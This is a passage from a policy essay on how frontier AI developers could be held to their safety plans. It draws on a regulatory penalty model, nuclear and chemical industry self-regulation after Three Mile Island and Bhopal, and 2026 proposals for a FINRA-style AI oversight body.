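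It implies that developers will avoid the expensive precautions, such as delaying a profitable model for many months or not releasing it at all. Developers would have the weakest evidence that these precautions were worthwhile, even though they may matter most if a model turns out to be dangerous. The reply also works best for the richest developers. A struggling company may have little to lose, and may see a risky release as its only chance of catching up.

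The people behind a firm also have more at stake than the firm's value. A pension fund that owns a little of almost every large company would suffer if a catastrophe did $10 trillion of damage, even if the developer responsible were a small part of its holdings. Executives and engineers would live through it too, as would their families. But the fund can press a developer to be careful only if it can tell careful developers from careless ones, which is the problem in Lenox's table. Executives' and engineers' motives don't depend on outsiders, and may be the best reason to expect more care than the financial calculation predicts. But these motives are hard to measure, and they compete with the belief, common in competitive industries, that one's own company is the responsible one and should stay ahead.

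Larger firms have a further incentive to behave well, which is to protect their reputation. Tasman Asia Pacific points out that many have spent money on their image because they depend on the opinion of the wider community and the government as well as that of their customers. An insurer told the Australian Treasury's taskforce that damage to a brand from breaking a code could be very costly to repair. This incentive works well against harms that people find out about. A developer might suffer badly if it were caught ignoring its own safety framework, but its reputation would not suffer if nobody found out.

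### Seeing conduct without seeing results

Another reply is that outsiders may see whether a developer takes a precaution even if they can't see what the precaution achieves. They could check whether it tested a model before release, limited access to the weights, or delayed a launch when it had committed to do so in its framework. The sites Short and Toffel studied improved when regulators watched them, and much of what a regulator sees on a visit is conduct, such as whether staff maintain the equipment and keep proper records. Lenox's remedy for weak industry schemes, monitoring members and expelling those that break the rules, also relies on observing conduct.

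This would move frontier AI from the bottom left of Lenox's table to the top left. Customers and investors still couldn't assess how likely each developer was to cause a catastrophe, but they could tell developers apart by what they do. A bank choosing a model might insist on a developer that had passed an independent check, much as a company hires a professionally qualified accountant without being able to judge the accounts. Governments could do the same when they buy AI services.

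Holmström and Milgrom's argument then also applies to conduct. If outsiders reward developers for the precautions they can see, developers will put their effort into those precautions, some of which may be useless. A company might publish a long report on every model while cutting the research it needs to choose its tests. It therefore matters who decides what outsiders look at. A UK government evidence review found that firms can contribute valuable expertise when they help design a scheme, but that giving them too much influence may lower its standards.

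Outsiders also need a way to confirm that the conduct took place. When a developer publishes a framework and says it ran the tests, customers and investors usually have only its word. Clean Air Act inspectors, by contrast, could visit a factory and examine its equipment and records.

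## The view that hidden outcomes require processes that outsiders can inspect

People who hold the third view think the two pieces of advice from regulatory research address different questions. One is that a government should regulate how firms manage risk when it cannot measure results. The other, to avoid self-regulation where nobody can see results, is about enforcement, since whoever holds a firm to its rules must be able to tell when the firm breaks them. A government can follow both by requiring frontier developers to plan for catastrophic risks and giving inspectors enough access to check that they do.

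On this view, hidden outcomes undermine both performance-based rules and voluntary promises, so inspecting the process matters more. *Management-Based Regulation* comes close to this position. It recommends planning requirements for hidden harms and concludes that a government will usually need to enforce them. It supports this conclusion with a model of how penalties affect a firm that has to write a safety plan and then decide whether to follow it.

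### Two decisions and two penalties

In the model, a firm first decides whether to study its risks and write a plan, which costs *Cp*. Once it has a plan, it learns *M*, its gain or loss from carrying the plan out. *M* is positive if the plan saves money, for instance by cutting waste, and negative if it costs more than it brings in.

The government can penalise the firm at either stage. *P1* is the expected penalty for not planning, and *P2* is the expected penalty for writing a plan and not carrying it out. An expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance that the firm has to pay it. The firm has three options:

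| What the firm does | What it gains or loses |
|---|---|
| Writes no plan | −*P1* |
| Writes a plan and carries it out | *M* − *Cp* |
| Writes a plan and ignores it | −*Cp* − *P2* |

A firm that already has a plan has spent *Cp*, so it carries the plan out only if doing so costs less than risking *P2*. Before planning, it must estimate *M*, and the model calls this estimate *E(M)*. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a firm that sees a 10 per cent chance of finding a way to save $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing useful. Its *E(M)* is $100,000, so without any law it will plan if planning costs less than that.

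They then ask what a firm would do if both penalties were zero, which produces four scenarios:

| Scenario | Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law must penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| B | No | Yes | Failing to plan |
| C | Yes | No | Failing to carry out the plan |
| D | No | No | Both |

Only scenario A needs no law, because the firm's own interests lead it to make the right choice at both stages. An AI developer may be in this position when it protects its model weights from theft.

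In scenario B the firm wouldn't look for a problem but would willingly fix one it found. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relies on this willingness, since it requires firms to write a plan but not to carry it out. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had found through planning. Similarly, a developer might not pay for a thorough search for flaws in its internal software, but would repair any that a search found.

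Scenario C is the reverse, since the firm investigates willingly and then dislikes what it finds. A developer might test a model's knowledge of biology because drug companies want to buy it, and learn that the same knowledge would help someone make a weapon. If the developer filtered the knowledge out, it would lose those customers.

In scenario D the firm has no reason to look for risks or act on them. Coglianese and Lazer think this is probably the most common case, and they put food safety in it because illnesses are so hard to trace. The gravest AI risks probably also belong in scenario D when the remedy is to delay or withhold a profitable model.

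The same developer can be in scenario A for cheap precautions and scenario D for expensive ones. People who defend voluntary frameworks by pointing out how much a large developer has to lose are in effect arguing that most precautions belong in scenario A. That may be right for security and some testing, but it is much harder to believe about a delay that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### A developer that ignores its own plan

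Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer would spend $20 million on testing a new model and writing a risk plan. It already suspects that the plan will call for a delay costing $300 million, so *M* is minus $300 million. The expected penalty for having no plan is $80 million. The fine for ignoring a plan is $1 billion, but the regulator has only a 5 per cent chance of detecting the breach, so *P2* is $50 million.

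The developer loses $80 million if it writes no plan, $320 million if it writes one and delays the model, and $70 million if it writes one and ignores it. It therefore writes the plan and releases the model on schedule, and to the public it looks like a company that takes safety seriously.

Raising *P2*, the obvious remedy, can stop the developer from planning without making it delay. If the regulator hired more inspectors and increased its chance of detection to 35 per cent, *P2* would be $350 million. Ignoring the plan would then cost the developer $370 million in all, more than the $320 million cost of delaying. But writing no plan would still cost only $80 million, so the developer would stop planning. It would do so as soon as *P2* passed $60 million, when the chance of detection rose above 6 per cent.

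Raising *P1* alone doesn't help either, because the developer already writes a plan. To make the developer carry out the delay, the government must raise *P2* above $300 million and *P1* above $320 million. Raising *P1* is probably easier, since an inspector can quickly discover that a company has no plan, while raising *P2* requires the inspector to find out what the company did.

Larger fines can't always make up for weak detection. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the fine for ignoring the plan would have to exceed $6 billion to deter a developer. A developer worth $5 billion couldn't pay that, so its expected penalty could never rise above $250 million, and it would still ignore the plan. This is Shavell's problem of firms that can't pay for the harm they do, applied to fines. To deter such a developer, the regulator has to raise the chance of detection.

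These figures leave out another option for the developer, which is to spend $1 million on a superficial plan that finds no danger and recommends no delay, and then follow it faithfully. If the regulator accepted the plan, the developer would owe no penalty. Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to write plans that minimise their own costs wherever regulators can't evaluate planning. An inspector therefore has to judge the quality of the plan as well as whether the company followed it.

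The inspector needs to see different things in each scenario. In scenario B, the inspector may only need to check that the firm hired trained people and studied the causes of its hazards, since the firm will act on what they find. In scenario C, the inspector must see the firm's data, know enough to tell whether the plan fits the data, and check that the firm carries the plan out. In scenario D, the inspector must do all of this and also check that the firm looked hard enough in the first place.

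### The incentive not to look

A government might prefer a lighter rule that lets developers decide what to promise and punishes them only for breaking their promises. In the model, this means setting *P1* at zero and *P2* above zero. *Management-Based Regulation* warns against such a rule because some firms will avoid planning if they know that a regulator may force them to carry out any plan they write.

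Coglianese and Lazer show this by extending their example of the firm that might save $1 million. They add a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a measure that helps only the public and that the regulator will force the firm to adopt at a cost of $2 million. The firm's expected gain is still $100,000, but it now also has an expected loss of $200,000. It therefore decides not to plan, although it would have planned without regulation.

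A law on testing models for dangerous capabilities carries the same risk. Suppose a test costs $2 million. It has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault that the developer could fix, making the model more useful and earning the developer $50 million. It also has a 10 per cent chance of showing that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, in which case the right response is a delay costing $300 million.

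With no law, the developer can ignore the finding about weapons, so it expects to gain $5 million from a test that costs $2 million, and it runs the test. If a law forces it to act on whatever it finds, it also expects to lose $30 million, so it doesn't run the test. If the model is dangerous, it reaches the public either way, but under the law nobody knows that it is dangerous, including the employees who might have argued against releasing it.

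A developer could keep testing and still avoid unwelcome results by using less skilled users or giving them less time. It could also set the threshold in its safety framework so high that no model is likely to cross it, or leave a worrying result out of the report. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a law requiring firms to carry out their plans must also contain some planning requirements, even if these only let the regulator see the planning. For AI, such a law might list the dangers that every developer has to test for and let inspectors see all the results, including those from tests the developer abandoned.

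Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the chief task of frontier AI regulation, at least for now, may be to use this sort of evidence-gathering to reduce uncertainty about the risks before dangerous properties clearly emerge. They would regulate companies, perhaps those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year, instead of models above a certain size.

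Ball and Ramakrishnan favour regulating whole companies because they think a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. A 2024 California bill would have covered only models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train, so it would almost certainly have missed o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A law that covers the whole company also reaches activities unconnected with any one model, such as monitoring for sabotage by its own staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't endorse particular requirements, so their proposal settles which companies a regulator would cover but not what inspectors would look for.

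### When no accident exposes the broken plan

In the model, hidden outcomes affect the chance that a firm is caught ignoring its plan. Regulators can examine the plan before it takes effect, during inspections, or after an accident. In an industry with regular accidents, a firm that ignores its plan risks being caught either by inspectors or after an accident, when investigators will compare the plan with what the staff were doing.

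If the developer from the earlier example worked in an industry like that, inspectors would still have a 5 per cent chance of catching it, but there would also be a separate 30 per cent chance that an accident exposed the ignored plan. The chance of at least one happening would be 33.5 per cent. With a $1 billion fine, *P2* would be $335 million, enough to make the developer carry out the delay, provided *P1* was also high enough. If accidents never happened, *P2* would fall to $50 million, which is too low, and inspectors would have to catch the developer more than six times as often to make up the difference.

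Smaller incidents may expose some broken promises, but a catastrophe would expose them too late, and the developer might no longer be able to pay the fine. The model therefore supports inspection more strongly for frontier AI than for chemical plants or meat packers, where accidents and illnesses reveal some violations to the regulator.

Hidden outcomes matter much less for *P1*, because a regulator can notice that a company has no plan even if no accident occurs. Weak inspection of AI developers is therefore most likely to produce companies that write plans and ignore them.

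Coglianese and Lazer mention methods of detection that don't depend on visits, such as protecting whistleblowers, punishing firms that falsify data, and measuring some of the data independently. Protecting a safety researcher who tells a regulator that managers ignored a test result may raise *P2* more cheaply than hiring another team of inspectors.

A regulator can also require its approval before plans take effect. Canada required this of fish processors, while the United States did not, apparently because its agency had too little money to review plans for so many sites. Coglianese and Lazer think early involvement is more useful where good plans are hard to specify in advance, and where firms are tempted to obscure their data. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, and there are few enough developers for an agency to read every plan. But approval improves only the plan, so the regulator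 still needs to check that the developer follows it.

### Continuous supervision

How often inspectors should visit depends on what they are checking. An occasional visit is enough to confirm that a food company has installed refrigeration, because the equipment will still be there next month. Coglianese and Lazer think that checking whether staff keep surfaces clean may require a nearly constant presence, since some firms will clean only when the inspector is there.

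Developers take both kinds of precaution. A secure facility for storing model weights is like the refrigerator. Whether staff read a monitoring system's alerts, or whether a manager overruled a warning the night before a launch, is more like the cleaning.

Some advocates therefore want regulators to supervise frontier developers continuously. A permanent team would learn how one company works and would have the right to request documents, question staff and investigate anything that looks odd. American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants, and bank supervisors assign teams to the largest banks. Continuous supervision could also cover models that a developer uses internally but hasn't released, which a review timed to a product launch would miss. Such supervision is expensive, but there are only a few companies to supervise.

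The main danger is that supervisors come to see things as the company does. Coglianese and Lazer warn that vague rules make this more likely, because a sympathetic inspector can interpret them in the firm's favour. Supervisors of AI developers would have to apply many vague rules.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that private auditors do similar work. The auditors would have access to training processes, records of decisions and the inner workings of models, and could interview staff. They would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, review major changes such as new releases when they happened, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily. An audit's conclusion would lapse when its assumptions no longer held.

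Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out significant deception only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the next one up as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but they say the top two aren't yet feasible. This is a serious limitation for the third view, because in the worked example the developer that most needs watching intends to ignore its plan and has a $300 million incentive to mislead an auditor.

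Outside access also has to be able to change what a laboratory does. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, reply that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. They want a supervisor with the authority to stop a system. They also want a record, written before each important decision, of who is making it, who objects and whether it can still be undone.

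A supervisor who can block a release doesn't need a fine of more than $300 million, because the developer can no longer ignore its plan. But the supervisor has to learn of the danger in time. For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish their arrangements, and leave the power to stop a system to later contracts and laws.

### Paper inspections and missing penalties

One objection is that inspectors may see only paperwork. American inspectors visited fish processors once a year and checked a single product line, and in about half of the visits that line wasn't running, so they could only read the records. A developer could likewise show an auditor the minutes of a safety meeting that had no effect on the launch. In the model, such an inspection raises *P1*, because it confirms that a plan exists, but does little to raise *P2*. Continuous supervision would help, since supervisors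 could attend the meeting, but they would still depend on the company for much of their information.

Inspectors also need a standard to judge the company against. The Massachusetts rules require a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, and two inspectors could easily disagree about what that means. The federal Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents is much more specific, requiring written instructions for each process on matters such as starting up, shutting down in an emergency and inspecting equipment. More detailed rules make inspection easier, but they leave the company less freedom, and preserving that freedom was the reason for regulating its planning.

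The other main objection is that the model assumes penalties, but the law sets none for voluntary frameworks. If both penalties are zero, the developer in the example loses nothing by writing no plan, $20 million by writing one and ignoring it, and $320 million by carrying it out, so it should write no plan. Real developers publish frameworks, so they must get something from it, such as good publicity, reassured customers, the hope of avoiding stricter laws, or satisfaction in doing what they think is right. But a developer that gains $30 million in goodwill from publishing a framework does best by publishing it and ignoring the expensive parts.

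Inspection by itself doesn't solve this, since an auditor's report that has no financial consequences for the company leaves *P2* at zero. Brundage and colleagues hope to create private penalties through insurance and government purchasing. Suppose a developer would lose $400 million in profit from public contracts if an audit found that it had ignored its plan. It would then accept the $300 million delay if the audit had more than a 75 per cent chance of finding out. The developer would also have to lose something by refusing the audit, or it would refuse.

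A firm that chooses and pays its own private auditor will probably get a slightly more lenient one. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the government then has to work out both whether the firm broke the rules and whether the auditor should have noticed. Brundage and colleagues suggest an official body to audit the auditors and limits on people moving between auditing and the industry.

The model also assumes that managers respond only to money. Short and Toffel's finding about explicit threats suggests otherwise, and a government that raised both penalties as far as the example requires might discourage some managers who would have done the right thing anyway. But close surveillance helped in the same study, so the study is a stronger argument against relying on heavy threats than against inspection.

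## Whether a shared catastrophe makes firms police one another

A developer's rivals could also monitor it. They understand the technology better than most officials do, and they may have a strong reason to care what it does. If one company's model caused a catastrophe, governments might restrict every developer, and customers and investors might abandon the whole industry. This condition, called shared fate, supports self-regulation even when the public sees nothing, as long as firms believe that a disaster at a rival would ruin them too. The worse the potential disaster, the stronger their reason to prevent it.

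A shared catastrophe can give developers a financial reason to police one another. Suppose that each of ten developers would lose $100 billion if any one of them caused a catastrophe. A joint inspection scheme costs $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, which saves each developer $500 million a year on average. No developer would pay for the scheme alone, but each gains if they split the cost at $200 million apiece.

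Suppose that one developer could earn an extra $3 billion by skipping a safeguard, which would raise the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. This adds only $500 million to its own expected loss, so it skips the safeguard. But it adds $4.5 billion to the combined expected loss of the other nine, so they have good reason to stop it. The risk of a shared catastrophe therefore gives firms a motive to police their rivals, but doesn't make each firm careful. The policing works only if rivals can see what the firm is doing and make it stop.

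### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a fairly minor cooling fault at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to a partial meltdown of one reactor. Investigators found that the instruments and alarms were badly designed and that the company hadn't trained its operators properly for emergencies. According to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979. Shares in electric utilities across the country lost value.

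In December 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, the companies that ran U.S. reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman later explained that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", where a licensee is a company with a permit to run a reactor. Joseph Rees took the title of his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) from this remark. In the book, the first in-depth account of how nuclear safety changed after the accident, Rees judged that the industry had regulated itself with surprising success.

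INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. About every two years, a team that includes specialists on loan from other utilities spends around two weeks at a plant. They watch operators in the control room, follow maintenance crews, read records and question managers. The team lists the plant's weaknesses, the company has to say what it will do about them, and INPO gives the plant a grade.

INPO's grades mattered because its president gathered the utilities' chief executives once a year and showed them each plant's grade by name. An executive whose plant was near the bottom had to sit among people who knew that an accident there could close their own plants. Because they ran the same kind of business, he couldn't easily tell them that they didn't understand his problems.

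The utilities jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants. It requires them to belong to INPO and considers their INPO grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also requires every reactor operator in the country to contribute if an accident costs more than the responsible company's own liability policy covers. The maximum contribution is more than $100 million for each reactor. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, notes that private insurers offer policies of only $500 million, so a serious accident could easily exceed the policy and require the other operators to pay.

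INPO's evaluators could see things the public couldn't, such as whether supervisors tolerated shortcuts and whether crews repaired a faulty valve or worked around it. INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that staff will speak frankly. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, so people living near a badly graded plant didn't learn its grade. INPO's example supports the claim that firms can police one another without public scrutiny, but outsiders have to take much of its success on trust.

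The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) lacked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close plants. According to King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), INPO twice chose to give the Commission its own assessment of a member. The Commission then inspected the member, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

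At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure helped to remove the operating company's two top executives, but only after the government had stopped the reactors. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the company's recovery plan, and the two executives soon left.

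The government's role had weaknesses too. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a campaigning watchdog, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had not made. The Commission had listed some of these issues as "resolved" as early as 1978. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking coolant had eaten through nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving a layer a quarter of an inch thick. Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer, blames managers who repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of cost and pressure to restart the reactor. INPO had been evaluating plants for two decades by then, but neither it nor the Commission prevented the damage.

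It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every nuclear utility joined, so there were no non-members for comparison. The Commission was tightening its rules at the same time, and operators were gaining experience. A well-run reactor breaks down less often, so many of INPO's recommendations probably made money for the plants that followed them.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

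Chemical companies had a similar motive after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989, the industry's main American trade association started Responsible Care and required all of its roughly 180 members to join. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as preventing pollution, running processes safely and preparing for emergencies.

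The codes left each company to choose its own targets. Each member of the association reported on its own progress every year in a document its chief executive signed. Leading companies could press the laggards at regular meetings, but the association expelled nobody in the early years. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because competition law limits how far rivals can punish one another.

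King and Lenox tested the programme by comparing members with non-members. They used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 sites between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, and compared each site's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict. Companies with well-known names were more likely to join, as one would expect if they had more reputation to lose, but so were companies that polluted more than similar firms.

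The programme's members cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox treated this result cautiously, because it lost statistical significance when they controlled for fixed differences between companies. They were more confident that members hadn't improved faster than non-members during a period when emissions across the industry fell by nearly half.

King and Lenox suggest that chemical companies were protecting their reputation more than the environment. A fishing community that overfishes loses its fish, so its members have to limit their catch. A chemical company suffers from a rival's pollution only if the public finds out and blames the whole industry, so its trade association can help by changing public opinion without reducing pollution.

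Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured the chemical industry's shared reputation by how much an accident at one company lowered the share prices of others. They studied 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at American chemical plants between 1980 and 2000, and tracked the shares of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their share price. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 per cent. After the programme began, it was negligible.

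Shared fate was real, but investors barely noticed it until a disaster had happened. Losses fell after 1989 mainly because accidents at member companies did less harm to other companies. Non-members benefited as much as members, so a company could enjoy the improved reputation without joining.

Barnett and King attribute much of the change to communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and companies helped one another respond quickly to accidents. If they are right, the programme reduced the damage a careless company did to its rivals without making that company more careful, so the rivals had less reason to police it. Andrew King, who worked on both studies, worries in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that such programmes may gain "undue credence" with regulators and the public.

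### Why accidents fell when pollution didn't

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reached a more favourable result in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a study of 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Such accidents occurred in 1.59 per cent of plant-years at members' plants and 1.12 per cent at other plants.

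That comparison understates the programme's benefit if riskier companies were more likely to join. To correct for this, the researchers needed a factor that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on its accidents. They used the share of a company's toxic emissions already covered by federal rules on hazardous air pollutants, because companies that had to cut these emissions anyway could meet part of the Responsible Care code at little extra cost. With this correction, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 per cent reduction.

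This estimate is much less certain than it sounds. It is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the estimate for fatal accidents isn't significant. It also implies that members' plants would have had accidents in 4.31 per cent of plant-years without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. When the researchers matched members' plants with similar ones, the estimated benefit fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The correction would also be misleading if companies replaced dangerous old equipment while they were cutting their air pollution. The researchers think this unlikely, because the two changes require different measures and fall under different agencies.

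In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, the same researchers, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants.

Their explanation for the difference is that accidents cost the company money and pollution often doesn't. An explosion destroys equipment, injures workers and raises insurance premiums. Managers can reduce the risk without spending much by giving it more attention, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Reducing pollution may require a company to redesign its production process, and it earns little from cutting emissions that the law doesn't limit. If this is right, peer pressure reminded companies to take precautions that were already in their interest, and failed when precautions were expensive and mainly helped other people.

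The studies' methods may also explain part of the difference. King and Lenox left out accidents because these are too rare to be a good measure of one company's performance. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran pooled thousands of plants over 14 years and so had enough accidents to analyse, but their margin of error was still wide.

In 2005, the association began requiring outside certifiers to check its members, which should have made shirking harder. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 plants before and after the change and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* reports a similar result for emissions at 821 plants. Serious accidents are so rare that a study can miss a modest benefit, but the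 results give little support to the idea that adding a certifier fixes a weak scheme. Unlike the Commission, the certifiers could not close a plant.

### How AI developers compare

Four differences between the nuclear and chemical industries seem to matter most. King and Lenox list three: the nuclear industry had fewer companies, less competition and a stronger regulator. The fourth is that INPO inspected its members, while chemical companies assessed themselves.

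| | Nuclear utilities | Chemical companies | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of firms** | Several dozen | About 180 members, among well over 1,000 firms | Perhaps a dozen |
| **Do peers inspect one another?** | Yes, about every two years | No | No |
| **Can a regulator stop a dangerous activity?** | Yes, the Commission can close a plant | Partly, since the law limits some hazards | Not through a licensing system in the United States |
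| **Does a less careful firm win business from its rivals?** | Very little | Sometimes | Often |

Of the conditions that help firms police one another, AI developers meet only one, which is that there are few of them. A small group can find out quickly who is cheating, and each member loses more if the group fails. But one large company that stays outside can undo much of the group's work. Thomas points out that every major American developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates work on risk. Developers in other countries may stay outside any American scheme, and a catastrophe caused by a foreign model could still damage American companies.

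Mutual inspection would be commercially riskier for AI developers than it was for the utilities. A utility in Ohio didn't compete for customers with one in Georgia, so it could let Georgia's engineers walk through its plant. An engineer on loan from a rival AI developer might learn how the company being inspected trains its models, which could be worth billions of dollars. Independent evaluators would avoid some of this problem, but a developer wouldn't feel the pressure a utility felt when it faced peers whose businesses its mistakes could ruin.

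The greatest difference is how much a company can gain by being less careful than the others. A utility that skimped on safety could save money but couldn't take its neighbour's customers, whereas an AI developer that keeps going while the others slow down may have the best model for months. Thomas quotes Anthropic as saying, when it dropped a safety guarantee in 2026, that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

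Developers have also made spending commitments that are hard to reverse. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026), an opinion piece arguing for public licensing, puts Anthropic's reported commitments to computing infrastructure at $518 billion or more over a decade. About 80 per cent of that reportedly cannot be cancelled. A company that has to pay for computers whether or not it uses them loses a great deal by slowing down, even if its managers fear a catastrophe.

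Both older schemes also began after a disaster. Three Mile Island was unusually useful as a warning because it frightened the whole nuclear industry without destroying it. AI developers might get a similar warning, but their first serious accident could be far worse.

### Calls to slow down together

In 2026, some AI developers began to talk as the nuclear utilities had after Three Mile Island, though they had not had a comparable accident. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Besides the permanent access for outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised, he called for the industry to coordinate how fast it improved its models and for governments to cooperate internationally.

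In the first reactions to Amodei's suggestion to slow AI development, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right" (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026).

According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models. His position is reasonable if each company can recognise its own dangers and would suffer most of the harm from ignoring them. It is much weaker if a catastrophe at one company would harm them all, because the others would then depend on Meta's judgement without being able to check it.

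A company can admit outside evaluators on its own, at moderate cost. Shared fate is supposed to let companies coordinate the pace of development as well, but that requires each company to give up an advantage while trusting the others to do the same. Their agreement in public statements is weak evidence that they would. An agreement among rivals to slow their products could also break competition law, even if its real purpose were safety.

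The developers' September promises also gave nobody the power to punish a company that broke them. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), each company must set up internal controls, give a team the authority to run them, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work. The libertarian think tank welcomes the commitment's flexibility and notes that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break their public promises.

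That would be a small version of the gorilla in the closet, though penalizing only broken promises encourages companies to promise little. The commitment also covers each company's own controls and lets the company choose its auditor, so signatories don't have to inspect one another. An INPO for AI would need its members to inspect one another, or at least to let a common body inspect them.

### A supervised industry body

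Proposals for such a body multiplied during 2026. Most copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. In July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with the industry's help. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a FINRA-style regulator. In September, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies were exploring a standards body of their own.

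In Thomas's detailed version, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every developer above a certain size to join the industry body, which could be the Frontier Model Forum. The body would write the safety rules, and the agency would have final say over them. Small changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, while larger ones would go through public comment and approval within months. Each developer would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. The body could fine a member, suspend its model, or in extreme cases bar it from operating.

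This design addresses the hypothetical developer that stands to earn $3 billion by skipping a safeguard. If the body could suspend its model, the developer would lose that income. Compulsory membership would stop companies from benefiting from the industry's better reputation without helping to pay for it, as non-members did under Responsible Care. A law could also protect members from competition lawsuits for agreeing on common safety rules.

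Thomas also discusses how the law could strengthen shared fate. In some versions of the private governance Ball proposes, all members of a certified body lose their protection from lawsuits if one member's lapse causes the government to withdraw its certificate. Each member then has a reason to watch the others before any catastrophe. The threat works only if the government is willing to carry it out, and punishing a dozen careful companies for one careless one would be difficult. The threat could also tempt members to hide one another's lapses, since exposure would hurt them all.

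The same temptation would exist in a FINRA for AI. With only a dozen members, each would have great influence over the rules, and they might all prefer a test that none of their models would fail. Thomas acknowledges this danger and relies on independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene to counter it. Steele (2026) is more sceptical. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, he draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that such bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

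Finance also differs from AI in how failures of oversight become known, which Thomas doesn't fully address. FINRA missed Bernie Madoff's fraud, and Thomas thinks a similar offender would find it harder to hide among a dozen AI developers than among more than 3,000 brokers. That is probably true of deliberate cheating. But Madoff's scheme collapsed when his clients asked for their money back, so FINRA's failure became public and the organization set up a whistleblower office. A body that made its AI safety tests too lenient might get no such signal.

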